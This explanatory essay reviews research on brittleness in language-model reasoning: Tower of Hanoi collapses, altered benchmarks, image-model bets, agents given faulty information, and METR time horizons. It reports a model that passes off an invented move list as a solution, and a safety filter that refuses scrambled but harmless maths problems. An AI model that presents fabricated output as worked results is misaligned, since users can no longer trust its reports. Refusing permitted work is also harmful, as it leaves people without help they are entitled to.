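Claude 3.7 Sonnet's results do not fit a constant error rate per move. Its accuracy was nearly perfect at five disks and close to zero at eight. Even if it had solved only 90% of the five-disk puzzles, a constant error rate would have given 42% at eight disks. The position of the first error is also inconsistent with a constant rate. If the first error at eight disks typically comes around move 40 or 50, the error rate is about 2% per move, and a model with that rate would solve only about half of the five-disk puzzles. The models evidently made more errors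 per move on larger puzzles, even near the start.

Models should have had no reason to make errors earlier in a twelve-disk Tower of Hanoi than in a ten-disk one, because the shortest solution for twelve disks begins with the complete solution for ten. To move twelve disks to the third peg, a solver first has to move eleven to the second peg, and before that ten to the third. Yet Claude sometimes made more than 100 correct moves with ten disks and made an error before move 50 with twelve. The position of the first error varies widely by chance, so this comparison would be weak evidence by itself, but it agrees with the other results. Something other than accumulated slips made large puzzles harder from the beginning.

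Shojaee and colleagues answered the argument about slips with a different experiment. A language model normally picks each token partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero, the model always takes the most probable token. If unlucky picks had caused the failures, running the model at temperature zero should have prevented them. DeepSeek-R1 still collapsed, and its accuracy at eight disks fell from 18.2% to zero.

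This rules out random picks as the main cause, but not accumulated error, which needs no randomness. If a wrong move is the most probable one at some step, a model at temperature zero will make it every time. The setting also makes repeated runs nearly identical, so 25 answers give little more information than one. The effect was sometimes large. In Blocks World, DeepSeek-R1 failed from four blocks at temperature zero, but with the normal setting it solved 44.1% of the four-block puzzles and did not collapse until thirty blocks. Its failure at temperature zero is therefore poor evidence that it cannot plan with four blocks.

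### Why the models wrote less

When Chan reran the Tower of Hanoi, Claude 3.7 Sonnet behaved differently from nine disks upwards. It wrote that the full solution would take too many tokens, gave the correct algorithm, and then produced an incorrect list of moves in the requested format without working it out. Claude Opus 4, in its chat application, regularly declined to try. Chan concludes that the fall in reasoning is, if anything, evidence of good judgement rather than a mysterious limit, since nobody sensible would work through a thousand moves by hand when a short program will do. Chan also suspects that training plays a part, because reinforcement learning rewards models for solving mathematics problems and writing code, but hardly ever for carrying out hundreds of steps of an algorithm by hand.

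This explains why Apple found early errors with twelve disks, since a model will go wrong early if it stops reasoning and guesses at the list of moves. It also shows the value of reading a model's output. Shojaee and colleagues had the complete reasoning of Claude and DeepSeek-R1 but relied mainly on a program that extracted and checked the moves.

Chan's reading is too generous in one respect, because a person with good judgement would decline the task or offer the program rather than give a thousand invented moves as the answer. Claude had also already collapsed at eight disks, one disk before the refusals Chan reports. Gemini 2.5 Pro failed at about eight disks even when it had to give only a few moves per request, so the prospect of a long answer can't explain that failure. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues found that it also used fewer tokens per request once the puzzle became too hard.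 They interpret this as the model implicitly recognising that it cannot succeed, but an early mistake that cuts the run short could produce part of the pattern.

Researchers are still studying the behaviour. *Lost in Context* (2026) uses the Tower of Hanoi to look for what it calls "context anxiety" and to study how a model estimates the effort a task will take.

### River crossings that were impossible

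Under the rules, a boat that holds three people can get at most five pairs across the river. The first version of Apple's study used a three-person boat for puzzles with more than five pairs, and counted the models' failures on these impossible puzzles as reasoning failures. In the revised version, the researchers removed the impossible puzzles. They described the problem only as a change in the "puzzle dynamics" from six pairs on, and argued that their findings stood because the models had already failed at three pairs.

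That reply is sound, but it doesn't cover every failure. The puzzle with three pairs and a boat for two can be solved in 11 moves, so neither length nor impossibility explains the failure there. Accumulated slips don't explain it either. To fail most 11-move puzzles through independent errors, a model would have to get more than 6% of its moves wrong, yet the same model gets through 31 moves of the Tower of Hanoi almost every time.

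A solver who knows the method for the Tower of Hanoi never has to search, because a rule determines each move. River Crossing with three pairs has no such simple rule, so the solver has to look ahead and check who would be left with whom. Shojaee and colleagues reject this difference as an explanation, arguing that there are far fewer possible 11-move crossings than possible 255-move disk sequences. But a solver who knows the rule for the disks doesn't search through those sequences.

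"The Illusion of Thinking" suggests that the models had seen few examples of River Crossing on the web. Chan, a critic of the study, disagrees because the puzzle is well known as "missionaries and cannibals" or "jealous husbands", and solutions for three pairs are easy to find, including on Wikipedia. Chan found that the models did much better when the prompt used those names instead of actors and agents. They also sometimes gave the right answer when their reasoning had not reached it. The logic is the same under any name, so these results are evidence of memorization.

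In one of Apple's transcripts, Claude 3.7 Sonnet checked its moves poorly even with two pairs, a puzzle that takes only five crossings. It rejected several legal moves as violations of the rule, then missed a real violation and marked its solution correct. The prompt had included a valid solution to the same puzzle as an example of the answer format.

Dellibarda Varela and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro Apple's prompts with minor changes, using only solvable puzzles, and found that it had little trouble with two or three pairs and a boat for two. The collapse at three pairs was therefore specific to particular models. Gemini also solved puzzles with as many as 100 pairs and a boat for four. These puzzles need no planning, because the solver can take two pairs across, bring one pair back and repeat, so that no actor ever leaves their own agent. But 100 pairs take 197 crossings this way, and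 completing them all without an error is evidence against the idea that a model must fail once a solution gets that long.

Gemini had the most trouble with puzzles that had four or five pairs and a boat for three. A boat that size can get at most five pairs across, so very few sequences work and one careless crossing leads to a dead end. Adding pairs does not reliably make this puzzle harder, and a graph of results against the number of pairs can suggest a collapse or no collapse depending on the size of the boat.

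### The dispute over code

All the models in this argument could write a correct program for the Tower of Hanoi. In a small test, Lawsen asked four of them for a function that prints the solution for 15 disks, and reported very high accuracy with fewer than 5,000 tokens per answer. Lawsen ran too few trials for a precise figure, but nobody disputes the result. The disagreement is over whether Apple should have let the models use code.

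Shojaee and colleagues compare the ban on code to a mathematics exam. A teacher who asks for an integral by hand already knows that software can find it and wants to see whether the student understands integration. Programs that solve these puzzles are also so widely available that a model may simply reproduce one from its training data. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, uses the same comparison. In *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper*, he adds that success with code supports his view that AI needs to combine neural networks with explicit symbols and rules, since code consists of such rules.

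Chan asks why anyone should judge the language model without tools. Chat applications already let it run code, and a person faced with 1,023 moves would write a script too. Chan thinks a model understands the problem if it can write the algorithm, explain it and give a shorter form of the answer, even if it fails to write out all the moves.

Each side is right about a different claim. Apple was right to ban code if the question is whether a language model alone can carry out a long procedure reliably, and a test that allows code is irrelevant to that question. But the ban removes a tool that AI systems normally have, so it is a poor way to test what they can do for people. Neither test settles whether the model understands the puzzle, because a model that understands it may still make mistakes in a long list of moves, and one that doesn't may still recall a famous program. A better test would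 ask the model to write a program for a new puzzle with no published solution. Shojaee and colleagues come close to agreeing, since they grant that tools become valuable when the code is unknown and the model has to work it out.

They also ask how a model that cannot carry out a sequence of steps could be trusted to write complex code. The results partly answer this by showing that a model can write the program correctly even when it fails to carry out the steps.

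Marcus also answered the objection that people fail at long puzzles too. He said that we build machines to do what people do badly, and that a calculator that made human errors would be useless. This is a fair complaint about reliability, but it doesn't show that the models cannot reason, because the same standard would imply that people cannot reason either. He conceded that Apple should have dealt with the limit on answer length, but correctly pointed out that this limit could not explain the failures at eight disks.

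When critics argued that bigger models might succeed, Marcus answered that nobody can tell in advance which model is big enough for which task. A user who sees perfect results with six disks has no warning of the collapse at eight. This is his best point, and it holds whatever causes the failure. He also asked why anyone would trust such a system with molecular biology or military strategy if it cannot manage the Tower of Hanoi. That argument assumes that tasks that are harder for people are also harder for models. AI systems earned gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad a month later, which counts against that assumption, since olympiad proofs need far more thought than the Tower of Hanoi but far fewer steps.

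In *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*, Marcus cited a new benchmark of hard programming problems as further evidence that models struggle with anything unfamiliar, and he thought Apple's study still looked "basically correct". Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, was less impressed by the study and saw it as a more thorough version of the many trick questions that expose the models' failings.

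### Carrying out a known plan

In Apple's most puzzling result, models did no better when the prompt contained the algorithm. Chan's explanation is that the models already knew the algorithm but had difficulty carrying it out hundreds of times, so a reminder didn't help. Shojaee and colleagues replied by repeating the test on Checker Jumping, a less familiar puzzle, and again found no improvement.

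The reply is weaker than it seems, because the algorithm they supplied for Checker Jumping doesn't determine each move. It tells the solver to try every possible move in turn and back up after a dead end. The solver still has to do all the searching, and following the algorithm on paper could take many more steps than the 24 moves of the solution. The algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi does determine every move, but it is recursive. To move eight disks, the solver must first move seven, and to do that, six, and so on, while keeping track of all the unfinished tasks. *LEAD* (2026) uses a better design. It supplies the optimal strategy for both puzzles and requires the model to write the new position after every move, so researchers can distinguish a badly chosen move from a mistake about where the pieces are.

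*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) removed planning from the task, so errors could not be attributed to an inability to plan. Models were given a list of common five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. They were then given words from the list one at a time, and had to look up each word's number and add it to a running total. Almost all the models got the first step right nearly every time. Yet when they had to answer without written reasoning, even the best of the group, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of still being correct after 15 steps.

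The error rate also rose as the task went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with a mixture of right and wrong ones. The more of these were wrong, the more mistakes the model made at step 100. They call this effect self-conditioning. A model trained to continue text in the most likely way will continue a text full of errors with more errors. Larger models were just as vulnerable, but models that reasoned before each answer were not.

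Self-conditioning cannot fully explain Apple's results. A single illegal move was enough to fail a puzzle, and the answer contains no errors to imitate before the first one. Failed attempts earlier in the reasoning might have had a similar effect, but the reasoning models that Sinha and colleagues tested were resistant to self-conditioning. Their work does show that a model can have the full, correct method and still go wrong within a few steps.

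They also show why small improvements matter. With a steady accuracy of p per step, the number of steps that a model completes with probability s is

H = ln s / ln p.

For a success rate of 50%, H is 69 steps at 99% accuracy per step and 693 at 99.9%. The tasks a model can complete at that success rate therefore become about ten times as long, even though the same improvement on a benchmark of short questions is less than one percentage point and might look as if progress had stopped.

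Sinha and colleagues then measured how many additions a model could complete in a single answer with at least 80% accuracy. Without written reasoning, even very large models managed no more than six. DeepSeek-R1 managed just over 100, Gemini 2.5 Pro 120, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. If the errors were independent, GPT-5 made about one error in 10,000 steps and Gemini 2.5 Pro about one in 500. Addition is easier than the Tower of Hanoi because a model can group the numbers in any order, whereas each move in the puzzle depends on the one before. The figures therefore can't be converted into a number of disks. But their wide range shows that execution was improving quickly among models released within the same year.

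In November 2025, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues at the technology company Cognizant and the University of Texas at Austin solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without an error. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* describes their system, MAKER, which uses gpt-4.1-mini, a small model without long reasoning. MAKER makes a separate request to the model for every move. Each request contains only the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and the model returns the next move and the new position.

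A separate request for each move would not be enough, since even 99.9% accuracy gives practically no chance of a million correct moves in a row. MAKER therefore asks for each move several times and accepts an answer once it has k more votes than any other. In the worst case, where all the wrong answers agree, the vote picks the right one with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k).

With p = 0.999 and k = 3, the vote goes wrong about once in a billion moves, and the chance of a perfect run of a million moves is 99.9%. The calculation assumes that errors on the same move are independent. To make them more so, Meyerson and colleagues discarded answers that were badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, because these were signs that the model's reasoning had gone wrong and that it would repeat the mistake. One move still took 18 rounds of voting.

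Before the full run, they measured the error rate per move for several models and found that it barely changed as they added disks. This is the clearest contrast with Apple's data, where models made errors sooner on larger puzzles. When a model sees only one position and knows the rule, each move is no harder with 20 disks than with a few. The rising error rate in Apple's study must then have come from how the models handled the whole task: the long text, the need to track the disks unaided, or the tendency to stop reasoning and guess.

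In MAKER, people chose the strategy and divided the work into moves, and an ordinary program kept the record and counted the votes, so the result does not prove that the model can solve the puzzle by itself. Meyerson and colleagues say they wanted to test execution, not insight, and they leave aside whether any of this counts as thinking. The result still rules out one reading of Apple's experiment, that a language model cannot follow an explicit rule in a large puzzle. It also suggests why Gemini 2.5 Pro failed at eight disks even though it too worked in short stages. That experiment had no voting to catch errors, and it used Apple's standard prompt, which gives the rules of the puzzle but no strategy.

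Later reasoning models still collapse on large puzzles. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) tested reasoning models on nine puzzles, including Kimi K2 Thinking from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It again reports a sharp collapse on the Tower of Hanoi once the solution grows too long for a model to keep track of the disks. Some collapse is inevitable, because any system that occasionally makes a mistake and never corrects it will fail if the puzzle is large enough. To compare generations of models, researchers need to measure the puzzle size at which each one fails.

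## Do reported failures persist in newer models?

Many of the failures that critics reported in 2020 had disappeared by 2023, and others now show up only on harder tasks. But typing errors and false information still lowered the scores of the strongest models in 2026.

### The first lists of failures

In January 2020, Gary Marcus published a set of easy prompts that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, completed badly. In one prompt, someone put two trophies on a table and then added another, and GPT-2 gave the total as five. It continued "I grew up in Mykonos. I speak fluent" with "Creole". Marcus concluded that it was time to consider investing in other approaches to AI.

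Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, tried nine of these prompts on an improved version of GPT-3 in June 2022. According to his post *My Bet*, the model got between five and seven right, depending on how strictly the answers are marked. Some of the doubt comes from the prompts. Both models continued "I grew up in Trenton. I speak fluent" with "Spanish", which counted as an error. But people from New Jersey seldom say they speak fluent English, so "Spanish" is a sensible guess at the next word. When Alexander asked for the most likely first language of someone who grew up in Trenton, the model answered English.

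By then Marcus had made a second list with Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University. *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning* (Marcus and Davis, 2020) reported 157 tests of the original GPT-3, using about 80 prompts, most of them at two settings. GPT-3 succeeded on 71, failed 70 and gave flawed answers on 16. One prompt described pouring a teaspoon of grape juice into your cranberry juice and drinking it, and GPT-3 continued, "You are now dead." Alexander gave six of the failed prompts to the newer version and scored it 4.5 out of 6.

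Alexander re-tested only failures, which can make progress look faster than it is. GPT-3 chooses its words partly at random. Suppose it has a 50% chance of success on every prompt and never improves. Someone who re-tests only its failures will find that about half now succeed, and will miss the old successes that have become failures. Davis and Marcus (2022) made this objection in *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3* and ran the whole list again. The newer version succeeded on 40 of 80 prompts, which raised the success rate only from 45% to 50%. Some earlier successes had also become failures. In 2020, GPT-3 correctly answered that there were seven frogs on a log after two of six left and three joined. In 2022 it answered five.

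The second re-test was fairer, but it was too small to show that progress had been slight. The five-point gain has a margin of error of about 13 points either way, so the true change could have been anywhere from a loss of eight points to a gain of 18. The marking was also strict. One answer sensibly suggested that a diner ask the waiter for a spoon to eat soup, but it was marked wrong because it then suggested a fork if there were no spoons.

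Soon after GPT-4's release in March 2023, a user of the forum LessWrong gave it the fifteen prompts that Alexander had used, and it answered all of them correctly, according to *GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus-induced flubs*. The GPT-2 failures therefore lasted at most a little over three years, and the GPT-3 failures about two and a half.

Davis also found a large improvement when he repeated one of his own tests. In an October 2024 follow-up, listed in his *Reports on Informal Experiments*, he gave o1-preview mathematics and science problems that he and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson had used on GPT-4 in August 2023. A reader's comment on Marcus's newsletter quotes Davis's conclusion that the new model's performance was "very much stronger".

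By 2025, a newer model could already avoid a failure when a critic reported it. Early that year, Marcus asked the free version of ChatGPT, which ran GPT-4o, for a table of US states, and several were missing. According to *Gary Marcus now saying AI can't do things it can already do*, the reasoning model o1, which was already available to subscribers, listed all fifty states and made none of the errors Marcus had found. The failures that irrelevant sentences caused in Apple's 2024 study may also have disappeared, since GPT-4o lost at most two points on a later set from which an auditor had removed the ambiguous sentences.

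### Patches and general gains

A model might pass an old test because its developer trained it on the published failures. Marcus raised this possibility in *What does it mean when an AI fails?* (2022) and pointed out that outsiders could not check, because developers keep their training data secret.

A LessWrong reader doubted that merely collecting text from the web would teach newer models to correct published failures. Articles about failures quote the wrong answers, the reader argued, so a model that learns to continue such text should learn to repeat the mistakes. This is only partly right, because critics often explain the correct answer too. When the original GPT-3 proposed sawing a door in half to get a wide dining table through a doorway, Marcus and Davis commented that one should turn the table on its side or take off its legs. The newer version suggested taking off the legs when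 Alexander tested it, and turning the table sideways when Davis and Marcus did. Most people would suggest the same two solutions, so the match doesn't prove that the model learned them from the commentary, but it could have.

A tester needs to give both the old model and the new one fresh prompts of the same kind and difficulty to distinguish a patch from a general gain. Suppose an old model failed all ten prompts on a critic's published list, which the critic chose because the model failed them, but would get 50% of similar new prompts right. Its successor gets 90% of the published prompts and 60% of the new ones. The gain is 90 points on the published list, but the general gain is only 10. If the successor also scored 90% on the new prompts, the general gain would be 40 points, and memorized answers could not explain it.

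In 2022, Alexander tried a similar prompt of his own alongside each published one and found no sign that OpenAI had added Marcus's examples by hand. A LessWrong reader who reworded a couple of the prompts for GPT-4 got equally good answers. These checks were small and informal, but they are some evidence against the simplest kind of patching, which would fix only the published prompts.

Marcus's main reply, which did not depend on patching, was that the general problems remained in areas such as physical reasoning and keeping track of objects, even if models no longer failed on particular examples. He offered to bet that he and Davis would find many failures within a day of getting access to GPT-4. Alexander declined the bet in Astral Codex Ten's *Somewhat Contra Marcus on AI Scaling* because he also expected them to do so.

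So they agreed that new failures would turn up, and the bet would not have measured how common those failures were. A critic who keeps trying prompts until one fails will find a failure whether the model goes wrong once in two attempts or once in two hundred. Marcus himself expected fewer absurd answers per attempt from GPT-4 and thought it might take three paragraphs instead of one to break it. Testing that expectation would require prompts chosen before anyone saw the model's answers.

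### A bet about pictures

Alexander had chosen such a set for image models. In June 2022, he bet a reader called Vitor $100 that by June 2025 a model could draw scenes with each detail on the right object. The set had five prompts, including an astronaut in space holding a fox wearing lipstick. DALL-E 2, OpenAI's image model at the time, tended to put the lipstick on the astronaut. A model would make ten pictures for each prompt, and Alexander would win if, for three of the five prompts, at least one picture was right in every detail. Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* gives the results.

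| Date | Image model | Prompts passed | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | DALL-E 2 | 0 of 5 | Alexander |
| September 2022 | Google's Imagen | 1 of 5 | The data company Surge AI (Alexander had claimed 3) |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | 2 of 5 | Surge AI |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | 3 of 5 | Alexander |
| June 2025 | GPT-4o | 5 of 5 | Alexander; the bet's referee agreed that he had won |

Requiring only one correct picture in ten is a lenient standard. If a model gets each picture right with probability p, independently of the others, it passes a prompt with probability 1 − (1 − p)^10, so a model that succeeds once in fifteen attempts passes about half the time. Surge AI judged nine of DALL-E 3's ten pictures of a cat in a top hat to be correct, but only two of its ten pictures of a farmer with a red basketball, and both prompts counted as passes. GPT-4o far exceeded the requirement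 by drawing all five scenes correctly on the first try.

In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus accepted that Alexander had won but not that image models had mastered such scenes. The five prompts had been public for three years, so developers could have trained on them. Marcus asked GPT-4o for a stage with five characters, including a five-legged dog, a bear with three heads and a doctor carrying a bicycle with no wheels, and it failed four times in a row. Within an hour he had found half a dozen clear failures, and he predicted that such failures would still be easy to find at the end of 2027.

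Marcus also reported that GPT-4o correctly drew a scientist in a nightclub holding a blue frisbee with a red basketball resting on it. That prompt was about as complicated as the five in the bet but was not one of them, which suggests that the model had improved at such scenes and had not just learned the answers to the bet. GPT-4o had also failed, however, when Alexander asked for a fox in lipstick with a basketball under its arm, a newspaper with a given headline, and a raven on its shoulder holding a key. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 390*, Alexander replied that he had already dealt with Marcus's objections when he discussed that failure.

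Newer models therefore handled scenes with two or three linked details but still failed on scenes with five or more. That limit may have risen since. In April 2026, Willison posted a picture by ChatGPT Images 2.0 in which a police car chases a pelican on a bicycle, an astronaut rides the pelican and a horse rides the astronaut. Marcus had named a 2022 essay about image models after a horse riding an astronaut. But we can't infer how often the model succeeds from one picture that somebody chose to share.

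### Altered mathematics problems

Something similar happened in mathematics. OpenAI's o1-mini handled changes to the names and numbers in Apple's grade-school problems. But in early 2025 its score fell 16 points on MATH-Perturb's harder competition problems, which Huang and colleagues had edited so that the familiar method no longer worked.

The Ramanujan Machine group tested models on university-level algebra and calculus with ASyMOB, a benchmark of 17,092 problems that contain only symbols. Some alterations to the problems change a number or replace it with a letter. Others insert an expression that always equals 1, such as sin²x + cos²x, which makes an integral look harder without changing its value. Success rates fell by up to 70% for some kinds of alteration, but two of the most advanced models in the comparison, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, lost far less. Access to Python improved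 some weaker models' scores on altered problems by more than 30% but hardly helped the strongest models. This suggests that calculation errors caused many of the weaker models' failures, as they had for Phi-2 on Apple's problems.

Some open-weight models still do worse when the numbers in a problem are changed. In *Testing LLM Arithmetic Reasoning Generalization with Automatic Numeric-Remapping Attacks*, Barker, Lakha and colleagues (2026) used a program to put new, fairly small numbers into GSM8K problems and recalculate the answers. DeepSeek-R1 (70B), Gemma4 and GPT-OSS lost between 12 and 26 points. The selection runs in the opposite direction from Alexander's, because Barker and colleagues altered only problems that a model had first answered correctly, so they could find that it got worse but not that it got better. A model that is right 95% of the time on any version of a problem would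 therefore appear to lose five points. That still leaves a substantial loss unexplained, but the loss is suspiciously large, since most of the weaker models in Apple's study lost less. The program also checked its own output, and any mistake it missed in the answer key would count against the models. On two collections of simpler problems, accuracy mostly stayed near or above 98%.

In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) altered the text of problems from AIME 2024 and 2025 in 13 ways without changing the mathematics. Some alterations reverse the order of the words, or of the letters in each word. Others mix the words of two problems together or write the text in a zigzag across a grid. In nearly every case, the prompt explained how to undo the alteration.

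GPT-5.4's scores fell by 3% on average and Gemini 3.1 Pro's by 8%, while those of the open-weight models fell by up to 54%. All the models handled changes of vocabulary fairly well, such as when words were replaced with their opposites and the replacements were defined. Problems with scrambled letters were much harder, and two of the open-weight models scored zero on them. Even Gemini scored only 65% on AIME 2024 problems when the text ran alternately up and down the columns, though it scored 99% when the same text ran alternately left to right and right to left.

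Claude 4.6 Opus lost 52%, almost entirely because it refused to answer. Golikov and colleagues suspect that its safety filters misclassified the scrambled text as an attempt to get around its rules. A refusal is as useless as a wrong answer to someone who needs the solution, but it isn't evidence that the model cannot do the mathematics.

The open-weight models' drops in accuracy are hard to interpret for a different reason. Unscrambling a long problem letter by letter is a separate task from solving it, even if a person with pen and paper would find it easy. It also uses up tokens, and an answer that reached the 32,000-token limit counted as wrong. The benchmark also can't detect memorized answers, because a model that unscrambles an AIME problem recovers the original text and could then recall the answer.

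To test models without the unscrambling step, Golikov and colleagues gave them several ordinary problems in one prompt and scored only the last. Every open-weight model, from 7 billion to 120 billion parameters, was less accurate when it had solved other problems first. In the models whose internal states they examined, 10% to 16.5% of the attention in the middle and later layers went to the earlier, irrelevant problems. Frontier models lost less accuracy. A model may be able to solve each part of a task and still do worse as the task gets longer, as with the Tower of Hanoi, where newer reasoning models still collapse once the puzzle is large enough.

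### Typing errors and changes of wording

Misspelled words remain a problem even for frontier models. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) misspelled a tenth of the words in each question by replacing one letter with its neighbour on the keyboard. Averaged over four benchmarks, GPT-4o lost 8.0 points. The newer GPT-5.4 lost 9.3 points without written reasoning and 14.7 with it. Adding "um" or "you know" did almost no harm. Zhu and colleagues attribute the difference to misspelled words breaking into unusual tokens, which draw the model's attention away from the rest of the question.

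Some of the loss may come from the test itself. In the GSM8K problems, damaged numbers accounted for most of the failures. A person can read "expkains" as "explains", but if a typing error turns 48 into 58, nobody can tell what the original number was.

Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) checked their alterations for this problem in *Brittlebench* and found that 99.8% of the cases they judged still contained everything a solver needed. The table shows models' average loss, in percentage points, on six multiple-choice benchmarks. For each type of change, it uses the version that lowered a model's score the most.

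| Model | Typing errors and other changes to words | Quotation marks, spaces or blank lines around the question | Extra text, such as a persona | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen-32b | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama3.3-70b | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama3.1-8b | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

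Stray quotation marks and blank lines badly disrupted the smallest Llama model but barely affected the two commercial ones. Typing errors lowered every model's score by six to ten points, and the stronger models had no clear advantage. These figures overstate the usual loss because they are the worst of several results, which will look bad partly by chance. GPT-5 might also have done better with more reasoning, but reasoning does not reliably help. Across three kinds of word change, it reduced Claude Opus 4.5's average loss only from 2.8 to 2.4 points, and it increased GPT-5.4's loss in Zhu and colleagues' test.

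Romanou and colleagues also estimated how much of the variation in a model's results comes from wording. Let Y be 1 when the model answers an item correctly and 0 when it doesn't. Then

Var(Y) = Var(average score of each item) + average(variance of Y within each item).

The second part of the variation comes only from items that a model gets right in some wordings and wrong in others. It made up about half of the total for most of the open-weight models and more than a quarter for the commercial ones. Each model answered each wording only once, so this part also includes any randomness in its answers. The shares don't measure how many points a model loses, because a model that is almost always right has little variation in total.

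A single change of wording altered the ranking of six open-weight models in 63% of cases. That figure can overstate the disruption, because two models with nearly equal scores can easily swap places, and one swap is enough to count. The old and new rankings had an average correlation of about 0.9 when the change was extra spaces around punctuation, and about 0.65 when it was padding with quotation marks or new lines. A small lead on a leaderboard therefore means little, although the result doesn't cover the commercial models.

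Contradictory instructions also continue to lower models' accuracy. When Golsefid added hints to use the wrong operation, or orders to ignore the problem, all four models in the study eventually fell below 80% of their normal accuracy. It isn't clear that the models should have resisted these instructions, since a model that obeys the user's last instruction may be doing what the user wants, even though its answer doesn't match the answer key.

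### Agents with faulty information

An AI agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a file reader or a calendar. In *AgentPerturb*, Xu, Han and colleagues (2026) tested ten recent models as agents on 25 professional tasks from APEX-Agents, which covers banking, consulting and law, and 25 software tasks from Toolathlon. They altered one of four things at a time: the user's request, the written procedures, the record of earlier work or the description of the tools. Each alteration left out information, added irrelevant information or introduced false information, which gave twelve altered versions of every task.

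The table shows six of the ten models, with their scores before and after the alterations and the percentage of the original score each lost. The capability index comes from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis.

| Model | Capability index | APEX-Agents | Loss | Toolathlon | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 63 | 81.0 → 68.2 | 15.8% | 32.0 → 28.3 | 11.6% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 61 | 85.5 → 80.6 | 5.7% | 34.0 → 29.7 | 12.6% |
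| Kimi-K3 | 60 | 40.0 → 39.0 | 2.5% | 32.0 → 23.0 | 28.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 53 | 84.0 → 80.3 | 4.4% | 32.0 → 24.1 | 24.7% |
| GLM-5.2 | 53 | 72.0 → 52.3 | 27.4% | 16.0 → 7.1 | 55.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 52 | 88.0 → 47.0 | 46.6% | 28.0 → 21.4 | 23.6% |

Performance fell for all ten models on both sets of tasks, by an average of 21.8% on APEX-Agents and 26.4% on Toolathlon. It fell much less for the three most capable models than for the other seven, by about 8% versus 27% on APEX-Agents and 17% versus 35% on Toolathlon. Across all ten models, however, the link between capability and robustness was weak and not statistically significant. The two DeepSeek models are one point apart on the index, yet one had a drop ten times as large as the other's on APEX-Agents.

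The figures for individual models are rough because there are so few tasks. Each model tried each unaltered task once, so a Toolathlon score of 25% has a standard error of almost nine points. The consistency of the results, with all ten models losing points on both sets, is much better evidence than the size of any one loss.

Part of the drop in scores reflects a change in the task. When an alteration removed something essential, the agent had to notice and ask the user for it. On Toolathlon, missing details in the user's request lowered scores by far the most. False information is a different test, because people also tend to trust the documents their employer gives them. No people took the tests, so we can't say how often a person would have been misled.

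The agents rarely flagged problems, though. Xu and colleagues read all 30 cases in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash had completed the original task but failed an altered one. In 27 of them, the model's output never mentioned that anything might be wrong, and in none did it raise the possibility that its instructions, records or tools had been altered. A smaller change could also do more harm. For another model, Hunyuan-3-High, removing a tool lowered the success rate by about 5 points, while giving a tool a false description lowered it by 21. An agent can detect that a tool is missing and look for another way to do the task, but a tool with a false description still runs without an error message.

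## How are capability trends measured, and do they allow for brittleness?

Critics who cite brittle failures are usually disputing a rising capability curve, most often one of two. METR plots time horizons, which rate models by the length of the tasks they can complete. Epoch AI combines scores from dozens of benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Both already count some brittleness, because a model loses credit for failing a test task whatever the cause. But the test tasks are tidier than most real work, so both curves can miss failures that appear only in messier conditions.

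### How METR estimates a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes its current use there. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each is self-contained, and a program can score the result.

METR first finds out how long each task takes people. It pays professionals with an average of about five years of relevant experience to do the task as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI. The length of the task is the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. If one person succeeds in one hour and another in four, the length is √(1 × 4) = 2 hours. Where METR has no reliable timings, it uses experts' estimates or the times from its own quality checks.

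An AI agent then attempts every task six times, within a limit on tokens and time. METR fits a curve to the results that gives the chance of success at each task length. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes it as a logistic curve in the logarithm of human time, which is the same as

p = 1 / (1 + (t/H)^b),

where p is the chance of success on a task that takes people time t. METR chooses H and b so that the curve matches the agent's results as closely as possible. When t equals H, the chance is one half, so H is the 50% horizon. A larger b means that success drops off faster as tasks get longer. For any other success rate s, the horizon is H × ((1 − s)/s)^(1/b).

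In the following invented example, a model attempts 20 tasks of each length. The last column shows what its average results would be if something trivial, such as a misspelled word, turned one in five of its successes into failures.

| Human time per task | Tasks solved out of 20 | Tasks solved if one success in five is ruined |
|---|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 18 | 14.4 |
| 16 minutes | 15 | 12 |
| 64 minutes | 10 | 8 |
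| 256 minutes | 5 | 4 |
| 1,024 minutes | 2 | 1.6 |
| **50% horizon** | **64 minutes** | **26 minutes** |
| **80% horizon** | **11 minutes** | **under 3 minutes** |

In the middle column, the odds of success fall by a factor of three each time the tasks get four times as long, so the curve fits exactly, with b = 0.79. On the same curve, the 99% horizon is 12 seconds. A model with a time horizon of about an hour may therefore be unreliable even on very short tasks. METR noted that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025, could reliably complete only tasks of up to a few minutes.

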